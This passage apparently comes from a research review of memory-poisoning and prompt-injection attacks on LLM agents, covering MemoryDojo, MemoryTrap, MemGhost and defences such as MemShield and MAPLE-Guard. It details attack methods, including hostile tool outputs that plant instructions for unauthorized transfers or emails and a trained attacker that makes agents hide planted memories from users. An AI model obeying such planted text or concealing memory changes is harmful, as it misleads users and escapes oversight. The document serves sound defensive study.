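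MemShield, the metadata check by Deshmukh and Das, looks for that kind of coordination. It flags a retrieved batch if its records share writers, arrived in a burst or came from the same context, and it sends borderline batches to a language model to judge. Over 12 attacks, the median share of poisoned batches caught rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judging model. The guaranteed limit on false alarms is about 8.2%, or roughly one clean batch in twelve, which could be a nuisance for an agent that consults its memory at every request. The method also needs labels that attackers cannot write, but FARMA's attacker can write them. Fragments planted weeks apart from different accounts would leave fewer signs of coordination.

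Checks that use a language model take more compute. Wei and colleagues measured about 3,600 tokens on the medical-records agent without a defence and 7,800 with A-MemGuard. They also tried a simpler auditor that read the retrieved text and removed anything manipulative or incoherent. It used slightly more, about 8,000 tokens, and AgentPoison still succeeded every time in three of the four configurations. An auditor with those instructions would have no reason to remove P or Q, since both are coherent and neither tries to persuade the agent of anything.

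## Five memory systems compared under the same attack

Most researchers have tested their attack on only one or two memory systems, and each team has measured success differently, so their results are little help in judging which designs resist poisoning best. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft built *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that runs the same attack against five systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. It also traces the attacker's text through each memory, which helps identify the stage where the systems differ.

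### The attack and the systems

The agent works through ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, such as creating calendar events, paying bills or comparing car rentals. Each task is a separate session with a fresh prompt. Before the session, the memory system retrieves records relevant to the user's request, and the software inserts them before the request. Afterwards, the memory system receives an account of the session, including the request, the tool outputs and the agent's messages and actions. The software leaves the retrieved memories out of this account so that the system doesn't copy old records into new ones.

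The attacker controls one tool output, such as an email or document, that the agent reads in the first session. The attacker plants text in it, called the payload, to make the agent carry out an unwanted action in later tasks. The action depends on the domain: sending a particular email (office work), recommending a particular hotel (travel), transferring $10 to a particular account (banking), or sending a particular direct message (Slack, a workplace chat service). The attacker does nothing further. The main test has 93 runs, each with 3 to 35 sessions in a single domain.

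A-MEM stored each session as a note and returned up to five notes, including linked ones. Graphiti returned ten relations, and Mem0 returned 20 extracted facts. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, keeps a small core memory that goes into every prompt. It also returned up to five results from its conversation history and up to five from its archive.

The fifth system is Memora (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It divides a conversation into segments and extracts facts from each one. It also keeps an episode for each segment, either a summary or the original text, and links every fact to the episode it came from.

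### Following the payload

*MemoryDojo* uses these measures:

- Insertion success is the share of runs in which the memory contains the payload after the session in which the agent read it. An exact copy, a reworded version and a fragment all count.
- Retrieval success is the share of later sessions in which at least one returned item contains the payload.
- Persistence means that a returned record has contained the payload since that session.
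- Propagation means that a returned record acquired the payload later. It may be a new record, or an old, clean one that the system rewrote.
- Behavioural reach means that the agent carries out the attacker's action in a later session.

Behavioural reach has two versions. For a run $j$ with $T_j$ sessions and the payload in session $t_j$, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the action in session $t$ and 0 otherwise. The share of later tasks affected is

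$$\frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_j)}$$

The share of runs affected counts a run once, however many of its tasks went wrong. Suppose one run has four later tasks and another has ten. If the agent carries out the action in seven tasks of the longer run and none of the shorter one, 50% of tasks and 50% of runs are affected. If it does so in one task of each run, 14% of tasks and 100% of runs are affected.

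Neither version counts the session in which the agent first reads the payload, so the payload can act only through memory.

### Before and after adapting the payload

The benchmark used a general payload first and then a version adapted to each memory system. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, adapted the payload using a description of how the system stores and retrieves records. It tested the payload on separate simulated tasks and revised it repeatedly, using feedback on the stage at which the payload had failed. A real attacker would have to know which memory system the victim uses, but would not need access to the victim's memory.

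The table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, before and after adaptation.

| System | Insertion success | Retrieval success | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
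| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

Four of the five systems stored the payload almost every time. Mem0 stored the general version in only 61% of runs, probably because its extraction model often left the payload out of the facts it extracted. Extraction seems to have been Mem0's main protection, because its retrieval rate was almost as high as its insertion rate, which means that a stored payload was usually retrieved.

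A-MEM's retrieval rate of 89.8% depends partly on the small size of the stores. With one note per session, the memory held at most five notes in 413 of the 709 later sessions, so a search for five notes could return all of them. Even if the search returned the payload in all 413 of those sessions, it must also have returned it in about 76% of the other 296 to produce the overall rate.

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by how often the agent acts on a payload it has retrieved. Before adaptation, the agent acted on retrieved payloads about 23% of the time with four of the systems and 14% with Mem0. Adaptation mainly raised these percentages. With A-MEM, the retrieval rate rose by less than four percentage points, but the agent acted on retrieved payloads 47% of the time instead of 23%, so the share of later tasks affected rose from 21.0% to 44.0%. With Letta,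 the rate of acting on retrieved payloads rose from 24% to 64%.

Letta's results before adaptation are also unusual in that the share of tasks affected was nearly the same as the share of runs. The payload affected few runs, but in those it affected most of the later tasks. In one trace with an adapted payload, Letta wrote the instruction into its core memory after the first session, and the instruction was still at the top of the returned memories before session 20. A-MEM has no such permanent place in the prompt. The general payload affected many more A-MEM runs, but usually only some of the tasks in each.

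Adaptation also changed when the harm occurred. With the general payload, the agent carried out the action in 21–25% of runs during the session in which it read the payload, and less often in later tasks on every system. With the adapted payloads, the rate was higher in later tasks than in that first session on all five systems. On Graphiti, the first-session rate fell from 23% to 4%, so a security test that stopped at the end of that session would have made the adapted payload look less harmful than the general one.

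The adapted payloads also worked on three models they had not been optimised for: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Across all four models, the attack affected 24–44% of later tasks with A-MEM, 30–49% with Memora and 0.3–9.3% with Graphiti, which had the lowest share on every model. Letta varied the most, from 5% to 46%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the payload for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

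### A harmless fact that leads to a poisoned episode

In one Memora run, the search returned 12 facts but not the episode containing the payload. Memora then added the seven episodes linked to those facts. One of them was the poisoned episode, which was linked to a harmless fact from the same session.

This is link expansion, and it gives an attacker many ways into the prompt. Suppose the agent reads an email from Northgate that mentions Tuesday deliveries and contains a hidden instruction to copy invoices to an outside address. Memora extracts the true and harmless fact that Northgate delivers on Tuesdays. It may leave the instruction out of the facts, in which case someone who inspected only the facts would find nothing wrong, but the original email text remains in the episode. When a question about delivery days retrieves the fact, link expansion adds the episode to the prompt, and the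 model reads the instruction.

Every fact from the poisoned session leads to the same episode. If the session yields $n$ facts and each has an independent chance $p$ of matching a query, the chance that at least one brings in the episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With eight facts and a 10% chance for each, this comes to 57%. Facts from one session often concern the same subject, so the chances are not independent. But a busy session still provides more routes than a short one.

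Memora also connects facts from different sessions through cues, short phrases that several facts can share. Its retrieval model can follow these connections, rewrite the query or stop searching. In principle, it could therefore go from a query to a fact from a clean session, follow a shared cue to a fact from the poisoned session, and reach the episode from there.

Xia and colleagues measured what the episodes contribute when there is no attacker. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Memora scored 86.3% with original text as episodes, 83.8% with summaries, and 83.3% with facts alone. Using facts alone also shortened the average retrieved text from about 8,500 tokens to 1,900. A developer could therefore close this route by using facts alone, which would lower the LoCoMo score by about three points. Summaries protect less reliably, because a summary might repeat the instruction.

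Graphiti also links its facts to the original text. In one banking run, it stored the payload word for word in an episode, but the relations it returned for a later query omitted the payload. The agent never saw the payload because the search in this test returned only relations and did not follow their links back to the episode. This explains how Graphiti could have an insertion rate of 98% but a retrieval rate of 33%.

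The protection depends on how a developer configures the search. According to Zep, Graphiti's standard search returns facts, but Zep also offers a configurable version that can return whole episodes. Returning whole episodes could expose an agent to the same problem as Memora.

The Memora trace shows that a payload can arrive through a link. *MemoryDojo* does not report how often the payload arrived only that way, because its measure of retrieval success counts direct and linked results together. The benchmark also compares whole systems, which differ in how much text they store, how they search and how many results they return, so it does not isolate the effect of links. For example, A-MEM's high retrieval rate might come from its links or from storing whole sessions as notes. Running Memora with and without its episode links, and A-MEM with and without its linking step, would separate these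 causes.

### How the payload spreads to other records

Suppose the agent retrieves the instruction about Northgate's invoices and sends a copy of an invoice to the outside address. At the end of the session, the memory system receives an account of the work, including this action, and may store it in a new record. A later search can return the original instruction, the new record, or both.

The payload can also spread when a system revises old records. A-MEM may rewrite the description of a clean note after comparing it with a poisoned one, and Letta can update its core memory. The current version of Mem0 never overwrites a record, so the payload can spread only through new ones. But Mem0 now also stores actions the agent reports having taken, such as booking a flight, and these could include one the attacker wanted.

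The table shows how often a propagated record was present when a search returned the payload.

| System | General payload | Adapted payload |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% |
| Letta | 22.7% | 53.5% |
| Memora | 37.7% | 52.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% |

In most of these cases, the original record was also retrieved. But in the tests with adapted payloads on A-MEM, Graphiti and Memora, 12–18% of the sessions that retrieved the payload retrieved only propagated copies. Deleting the original record at that point would have changed nothing in those sessions.

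*MemoryDojo* suggests that an instruction can look like an established practice when several records repeat it. FARMA's forged notes had the same purpose, but in *MemoryDojo* the agent writes the records itself, and they describe actions it really took. A check that only confirmed that the actions happened would accept them.

It is less clear how much propagation adds to the harm. Systems with more propagated records also tended to have more affected tasks, but each successful attack creates a new record of itself, so propagation could be a cause of the harm or a result of it. The published figures also don't separate new records from rewritten ones. A test that blocked new records and rewrites one at a time would help to show how much each adds to the harm.

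### Unrelated tasks and a longer history

Another 31 task sequences mix all four domains and share one memory, so the agent might retrieve a payload about bank transfers while planning a trip. The researchers ran each sequence four times, once for each of the attacker's actions.

A-MEM returned the payload for 66% of tasks outside the payload's target domain, compared with 82% inside it. But after retrieving it, the agent acted on it only about 5% of the time in tasks outside the domain, compared with 27% inside. The attack affected 3–6% of tasks outside the target domain on A-MEM, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, and none on Graphiti.

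The researchers then repeated these runs after loading each memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations, or about 500 messages. These conversations were harmless and covered everyday subjects, such as documentary recommendations. The table compares the runs with and without this history.

| System | Retrieval success | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
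| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0.0% | 37.9% → 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The history hardly affected whether the systems stored the payload, but it made all five less likely to retrieve it, because the earlier conversations took up places in the results. For A-MEM and Memora, the drop in retrieval explains nearly all of the reduction in harm, since the agent acted on a retrieved payload about 12% of the time with or without the history.

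Letta's results changed the most. It still returned the payload in roughly 200 later sessions, but the agent never acted on it. At the previous rate of 26%, about 50 attacks would have succeeded. Letta was probably less likely to move the payload into a core memory that already held other material, and an instruction in ordinary search results may influence the agent less. In a separate test within single domains, the share of later tasks affected on Letta also fell, from 46% to 7%, when the payload arrived halfway through a run instead of at the start. On Mem0, it rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

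These results are encouraging for agents with long histories, but Memora still carried out the attacker's action at least once in 45% of runs. The earlier conversations were also mostly unrelated to the later tasks. A history of genuine invoices and payments might displace a payload about bank transfers more effectively, because those records would match the same queries.

After the last task, the researchers asked each agent a question about the earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered correctly most often (77% and 75%), followed by Graphiti (70%), Letta (65%) and Mem0 (64%). A-MEM and Memora also returned the payload most often. Both can put long passages of original text in the prompt, which probably helps with recall and exposes the agent to whatever else the passages contain.

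### Why other tests rank the systems differently

ER-MIA, MemoryDojo and ShadowMerge measured different things. ER-MIA found far more damage to Mem0 than to A-MEM, while MemoryDojo found the opposite. On Graphiti, ShadowMerge succeeded 80% of the time, but the adapted payload affected only 9% of later tasks.

| | Piehl and colleagues (ER-MIA) | Luo and colleagues (ShadowMerge) | *MemoryDojo* |
|---|---|---|---|
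| Attacker's goal | Wrong or missing answers about stored facts | A chosen answer about one entity | An unwanted action in later tasks |
| Way into memory | Many false messages | One message from another user | One tool output during a task |
| Queries | Questions about the facts under attack | Five queries about the chosen entity | Every later task |
| Measure | Loss of F1 | Share of those queries with the attacker's outcome | Share of later tasks with the attacker's action |

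#### Mem0 and A-MEM

How the attack text reached memory probably explains much of the reversal. Piehl and colleagues sent short statements as ordinary messages, and they note that Mem0 will store such a statement if it seems plausible and important. An instruction inside a tool output looks less like a fact about the user, and Mem0 often dropped it. A-MEM kept the whole session, including the instruction. Storing more text may therefore have protected A-MEM from the false statements, by surrounding them with genuine material, but made it more vulnerable to the instructions.

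The measures also count different attacks as successful. A false denial that makes the agent reply that it has no information sharply lowers F1 but would not count as behavioural reach. If an agent answers the user correctly but also sends an unauthorised email, its F1 score is perfect, yet *MemoryDojo* counts the attack as a success.

Mem0 had also changed. According to Mem0, the version that only adds records dates from April 2026, and the description in *MemoryDojo* matches that version. Deletions, which may have added to Mem0's losses in ER-MIA, could therefore no longer happen.

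Differences in models and settings further limit the comparison. ER-MIA used small open models and ten retrieved records for both systems, while the later benchmark used a much stronger model, with five notes for A-MEM and 20 facts for Mem0. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every attack. Even within ER-MIA, A-MEM's advantage almost disappeared when the attacker knew the questions.

#### ShadowMerge on Graphiti

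Graphiti stored the attacker's content every time in both tests. It returned ShadowMerge's false relation for 80% of the target queries, but returned the adapted payload in only 31% of later sessions. The agent acted on the payload in 30% of the sessions where Graphiti returned it, or 9% of all later sessions.

Most of the difference probably comes from the content. A claim about a supplier's bank account fits naturally into a relation between two entities, but a general instruction to the agent does not, so Graphiti may keep the instruction in the original episode and leave it out of the relations it returns. The model that adapted the payloads had to preserve the attacker's goal, so it could not replace the instruction with a false fact about one entity.

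The success rate also depends on which queries are counted. ShadowMerge's rate leaves out the ten unrelated queries in each experiment. If the attack affected none of those ten, its success rate over all 15 queries would be about 27%. That figure comes from only ten entities, but it is still three times the one in *MemoryDojo*.

The 80% figure, though rough, is more relevant to a team that shares a Graphiti memory and worries about a colleague planting a false account number. The 9% figure is a better guide for an agent whose main risk is a hostile email or web page, but only if the agent's search returns relations without the original text.

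## An index file in a coding agent

Some agents put part of their memory into every prompt, as Letta does with its core memory. An attacker who gets a line into that part doesn't need to influence a search. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, both use a text file called MEMORY.md for this purpose, although it holds different things in each.

### What MEMORY.md contains

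Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a memory folder that Claude Code keeps for each code repository. The folder contains a topic file for each memory and an index, MEMORY.md, with one line per memory. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, but none of the topic files. This automatic memory is on by default, and the model decides what to save.

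*Memory System*, a third-party description of Claude Code's internals, adds that each index line is a link to a file followed by a short description, up to about 150 characters in total. At 150 characters per line, 25,000 bytes would hold only about 166 lines, so an index could reach the size limit before the line limit.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes MEMORY.md as a short, curated file of lasting facts and decisions, so it is not an index. OpenClaw loads the file at the start of a session. Detailed notes go into dated files, which the agent searches by embedding similarity and keywords. Today's and yesterday's notes also load when the user starts or resets a session. If MEMORY.md exceeds its size budget, OpenClaw shortens the copy in the prompt but leaves the file unchanged.

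### Why a loaded line needs no retrieval

A planted record that a search returns in 10% of sessions reaches about two sessions out of 20, while a line near the top of MEMORY.md reaches all 20. The line doesn't have to resemble the user's request or outscore other records. A long history of genuine memories also gives less protection, because other entries can't displace the line until the file reaches its size limit.

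The model still has to act on what it reads. An instruction about invoices will probably do nothing while the user is fixing a bug, but it will be in the prompt when the user asks about invoices.

### False facts and false pointers

A false fact misleads the model through what the line says. A false pointer misleads it about which file to open. Suppose the invoice-paying agent used an index like Claude Code's, with one line for Northgate that leads to a file with the supplier's bank details and the approval rule. An attacker could change that line in several ways:

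| Change to the index | Likely effect | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The line states a false account number | The agent can use the number without opening any file | The false number, in the index itself |
| The link leads to a file the attacker wrote | The agent opens the wrong file and trusts it | An ordinary-looking line; the false content is in another file |
| The description no longer mentions approval | The agent may not open the file before paying | Correct topic files and a slightly vague description |
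| The line is missing or lies beyond the size limit | The agent doesn't know that the file exists | Correct topic files |

A false pointer needs one more step than a false fact because the model has to choose to open the file, but the pointer can lead to far more text than fits on one line. The last two changes resemble the hidden record in an HNSW graph, since the genuine memory is intact but the agent has no path to it.

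When the index gets too long, Claude Code prompts the model to shorten it by merging entries and dropping stale ones. An attacker who made the agent save many trivial notes might therefore cause the model to remove a genuine pointer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Claude Code also follows some links automatically. A CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions written by people, can import other files, and those can import more, up to four steps deep. Claude Code loads all of them into the prompt at the start of the session, expanding the links without any search. When a project's file first imports something from outside the project folder, Claude Code lists the files and asks the user for approval, because other people may have committed the import to a shared project. It doesn't ask about imports from inside the project, where an attacker who can contribute to the repository could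 place both the import and its target.

### Cisco's MemoryTrap

In 2026, Cisco described how a hostile software project could take over Claude Code's memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) calls the finding MemoryTrap. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The post's author also works at Cisco.

The user asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted repository. The agent noticed that some packages were missing and offered to install them, and the user agreed. Package installers can run setup scripts, and in this case the script overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before each prompt and added its output to the model's context. Another change kept the memory feature on even if the user had disabled it.

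The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. The model therefore could not distinguish the planted text from rules set by the user or developer. In the first test, the model obeyed a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase. In the second, it advised the user to store a secret access key in a source file that would be shared with others, and gave no warning.

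The demonstration doesn't show how much of this was due to memory. The command in the global settings also put text into the context before every prompt, and Cisco gives no results for either route alone. An attacker who can run a script on someone's computer could also steal the keys directly. The memory files mainly added persistence, since the agent could keep giving bad advice in other projects long after the user had deleted the hostile project.

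Cisco reports that Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50, and OWASP confirms it. The change isn't listed in Anthropic's release notes for that version. The fix gives the planted text less authority, but Claude Code still loads the index into every session, and a script running under the user's account can still edit it. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers such scripts as trusted as the user and holds users responsible for checking what they install.

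### MemGhost

In MemoryTrap, a script edited the memory files, and the model only read them. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agent writes the false memory itself after reading an email. The attacker sends one email, never sees the agent's response, and can't try again.

An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, doesn't reveal this to the user in its visible replies, and uses the memory in an answer in a later session. The agent may read the email in the foreground, when the user asks it to check the inbox, or in the background, as part of a scheduled task.

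MemGhost is a small language model (4 billion parameters) that Zhang and colleagues trained to write such emails. They built a simplified imitation of an OpenClaw-style agent, let it read each candidate email, and rewarded the attacking model according to the result:

$$R = \mu\, J_{\text{store}}\,(J_{\text{hide}} + \lambda)$$

Another model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the agent adopted the false memory ($J_{\text{store}}$) and how little its reply revealed ($J_{\text{hide}}$). The small constant $\lambda$ keeps some reward for emails that plant the memory but fail to hide it. The factor $\mu$ is 1 if the agent wrote to a file that loads in every session and 0.2 if it wrote to a note that a search would have to find. For illustration, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 with $\lambda = 0.1$ give a reward of 0.81 for a file that always loads and 0.16 for a searched note. Training therefore favours emails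 that get their content into the files that always load.

Zhang and colleagues tested with a real mail server and 56 false memories not used in training. The memories covered health, money, security, false information and disrupted work. The table gives the share of cases that met each condition.

| Agent | Email read in | Stored | Hidden from the user | Affected a later answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
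| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

The abstract's figures of 87.5% and 71.4% are both for background reading. With Sonnet 4.6, the shares for storing and hiding are the same, which suggests that the model usually alerted the user when it refused to store the memory. Five simpler attacks that used handwritten templates never succeeded against either model.

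Zhang and colleagues built the second agent, a personal agent with memory files, using Anthropic's software development kit. It was not Claude Code, so the 71.4% doesn't measure how well Claude Code's index resists such emails.

The choice of cases also raised the success rates somewhat. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 false memories, placed each one directly in OpenClaw's memory, and kept only the 108 that then produced the harmful behaviour. The success rates therefore measure how often an email can plant a false memory that is already known to work. The researchers also started each test with a nearly empty memory and assumed that the email had passed any spam filter.

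#### Did the files that always load make the difference?

The results give little support to the idea that MemGhost depends on files that load in every session. When Zhang and colleagues switched off those files and gave OpenClaw a Mem0 vector store instead, background success was 85.7%, almost the same as before. This is probably because they wrote each later question about the false memory, so a search could easily find it. A better test would ask 20 varied questions and count how many answers the memory affected, as *MemoryDojo* does. In that test, a line that always loads should affect more answers than one that a search has to find.

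#### Defences against MemGhost

A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 92% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still stored the false memory in 49% of cases. A third defence that reviewed everything the agent had done missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40% on the Claude Code SDK agent. These percentages fit totals of 107, 108 and 52 cases, not 56, so the tests probably included false memories that MemGhost was trained on.

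Adding a line to the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done was much simpler and worked better. Full success in the foreground fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK agent. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so this helps only if the user reads the report and deletes the entry. It does nothing for background tasks, where the user may see no reply.

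OpenClaw now keeps MEMORY.md out of the prompt if its records show that the file contains untrusted material. This might stop the attack, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of it. The exclusion covers the whole file, so a hostile email could perhaps make the agent lose access to everything genuine in it. Users may also have trouble finding the cause, because OpenClaw records only the latest write to the file, which may not be the one that led to the exclusion.

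### What OWASP recommends

Memory and context poisoning has the code ASI06 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks that OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's nine guidelines and applies them to a health-tracking assistant. In brief, developers should:

- encrypt stored data and give each component as little access as possible;
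- scan new memories and model outputs for malicious or sensitive content before saving them;
- separate users' sessions and different subject areas;
- accept only authenticated, curated sources and limit how long data is kept;
- record where each memory came from and watch for suspicious updates;
- stop an agent's own outputs from automatically becoming trusted memory;
- test with attacks, keep snapshots for restoring earlier versions, and have a person review high-risk actions;
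- let unverified memories expire;
- rank memories by trust, and require two separate signs of trustworthiness before using one with serious consequences.

Several of these are hard to apply to a file like MEMORY.md. Ranking by trust has no effect on a file that loads without a search, unless the software also checks trust when it loads the file, as OpenClaw does. The rule about an agent's own outputs conflicts with the purpose of Claude Code's automatic memory, which consists of notes the model writes for itself. A scan of new memories that examined only what the agent saves would also miss MemoryTrap, because the script wrote to the files directly.

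Scanning both writes and reads would cover that gap. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that does this, OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06. The scanner would still have to recognise the text as hostile, and MemGhost's emails got past most of the detectors Zhang and colleagues tried.

None of the nine guidelines, as Velida quotes them, mentions links between memories. Recording each memory's source would help identify a false pointer only if developers treated the pointer as a memory with its own source.

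### Content or pointers

MemoryTrap and MemGhost both planted content rather than redirecting pointers. Cisco's script replaced whole index files, which would also have removed any genuine pointers in them. This was a side effect, and Cisco didn't examine how it affected the agent's access to its topic files.

People outside research have also planted content. According to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found 50 distinct attempts, involving 31 companies, over 60 days. The companies were trying to make assistants remember their products favourably and recommend them later. The count doesn't show how many attempts changed a recommendation.

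No public report appears to describe an attack on links or pointers in a deployed product. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because someone investigating bad advice would probably look for a false statement before checking whether an index line led to the right file. Evidence of an attack may also disappear, because Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files. An altered pointer could therefore outlast the transcript of the session in which it was altered.

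## Controlling the paths between memories and repairing the damage

Most of the controls so far check a record at only one point. For example, admission control by hubness acts before a record enters the index, and consensus checks act after retrieval. But a record that is harmless in one agent's private notes can do a lot of damage once other agents share it. MAPLE-Guard, a defence for groups of agents, therefore checks a record again each time it moves. Some poisoned records will still get through, so a memory system also needs a way to find them later, remove them and undo what they changed.

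### Memory links and inherited taint

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which each agent has a private memory and may also use a shared one. Many earlier defences for such groups watch the messages agents exchange. But a false record can spread without any message when one agent writes it, the software promotes it to the shared memory, and another agent retrieves it days later.

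Xiong and colleagues call each of these steps a memory link and describe it by five items:

$$e = (u, v, m, a, t)$$

Here $u$ is the source and $v$ is the destination, and each can be an agent or a memory. The record is $m$, the time is $t$, and the action $a$ can be writing, retrieving, promoting, reusing or updating. A memory link is therefore an event, unlike the stored links that A-MEM creates between notes. In the Northgate example, the stored link between A (the bank details) and D (the outside address) is not a memory link in this sense, but placing D in an agent's prompt would create one.

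In software security, taint is a mark that untrusted data carries and passes on to anything derived from it. MAPLE-Guard stores each record's source, writer and parent records, along with a verification state such as clean, unverified or external. A record with an untrusted parent inherits part of the parent's risk. A summary of a hostile email should therefore remain suspect, even though the agent wrote the summary.

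### One record at four gates

The guard gives each record a risk score, which is a weighted sum of eight signals between 0 and 1:

$$r(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\, r_k(m)$$

Suppose a bookkeeping agent reads an email from Northgate and saves record E, which describes Northgate's invoices as routine. The table applies the published rules to this record.

| Signal | Weight | Record E |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful origin | 0.24 | 0.85 |
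| Ancestry (steps in the record's history) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claims of success, such as "verified" | 0.14 | 0 |
| Wording that resembles an instruction | 0.14 | 0 |
| A fixed answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.12 | 0 |
| Trigger phrases | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same answer in most retrieved records | 0.04 | 0 |
| Distrust of the agent that wrote it | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The origin signal is 0.45 for an external source plus 0.40 for the external verification state. The ancestry signal is 0.18 because the record came from one tool output. An agent with no reputation gets the default value of 0.50. The total is 0.25.

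The record then meets the four gates, assuming that its own trust and hazard values don't trigger any other rule:

1. Writing. The gate rejects text that contains passwords or similar secrets. It quarantines a record whose total reaches 0.50 if its origin or ancestry is also doubtful. Record E passes.
2. Retrieval. The gate blocks a total of 0.48 or more. Record E passes again, so the bookkeeping agent can use it.
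3. Promotion. The limit for shared memory is only 0.34, and the gate also refuses any record with an external verification state. Record E fails for the second reason, and the guard quarantines it.
4. Reuse by another agent. This gate checks whether the record is active and whether the other agent may read it. Record E is now inactive, so the agent that pays invoices never receives it.

If the record had also contained the word "verified", the first gate would have quarantined it, because a separate rule catches records that have both a doubtful origin and a claim of success. An attacker could avoid that rule by leaving the word out, and the rule would also quarantine a genuine email that contained the word.

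The write gate can also add a notice to a doubtful record that its content is unverified and lower the record's trust, instead of blocking it. The original text stays in place.

Inherited taint has a limited effect on a record's score. The ancestry signal counts the types of step in a record's history, such as a handover between agents, and ignores how many ancestors the record has. Its weight is 0.20, so it cannot reach any of the three limits alone. If a summary of a hostile email receives a clean verification state, its ancestry will raise its score, but not enough to stop the summary.

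### What the extra gates add

Xiong and colleagues compared the full guard with a version that filtered records only at retrieval. Both versions used the same risk score, information about each record and feedback. The test used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, simplified so that agents choose an action. Each group of eight agents ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the attacker controlled three of them.

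Defence success is the share of tasks on which at least half of the honest agents answered correctly after three rounds. Retrieval damage is the share of honest agents' answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned record. Neither measures whether the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Version | Defence success | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
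| Retrieval filter only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, usefulness scores frozen | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All four gates, no feedback from correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The first two rows support checking records at several points. The benefit was larger when the agents were connected in a chain than in a tree. In the chain, the full guard's defence success was 82.5%, compared with 41.8% for the retrieval filter. In the tree, the figures were 86.8% and 79.5%. Each figure comes from one run of 200 tasks, so the differences between arrangements are uncertain.

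The last row matters more for a deployed system. After each task, the full guard uses the benchmark's reference answers to check whether the group was right, then updates the records the agents used. Without this feedback, all four gates together did only slightly better than the retrieval filter did with it. Xiong and colleagues did not test the retrieval filter without feedback, so the value of the extra gates in that case is unknown.

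Of the guard's four gates, the promotion gate matters most. On LongMemEval, a benchmark about long user histories, removing it lowered defence success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised retrieval damage from 0.9% to 14.5%. Removing any one of the other three caused smaller losses. This fits the example of record E, since promotion exposes a record to every other agent.

### Combining MAPLE-Guard with PIGuard

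PIGuard is trained to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Its designers tried to stop it from flagging harmless text just because it contains suspicious words. Xiong and colleagues used PIGuard to screen memories as they were retrieved, then added MAPLE-Guard's score, updates and gates. The table gives results with the Gemma model on LongMemEval and CSQA, a set of common-sense questions.

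| Measure | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success, CSQA | 78.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Defence success, LongMemEval | 55.4% | 42.3% | 69.6% |
| Retrieval damage, CSQA | 22.5% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| Retrieval damage, LongMemEval | 4.1% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

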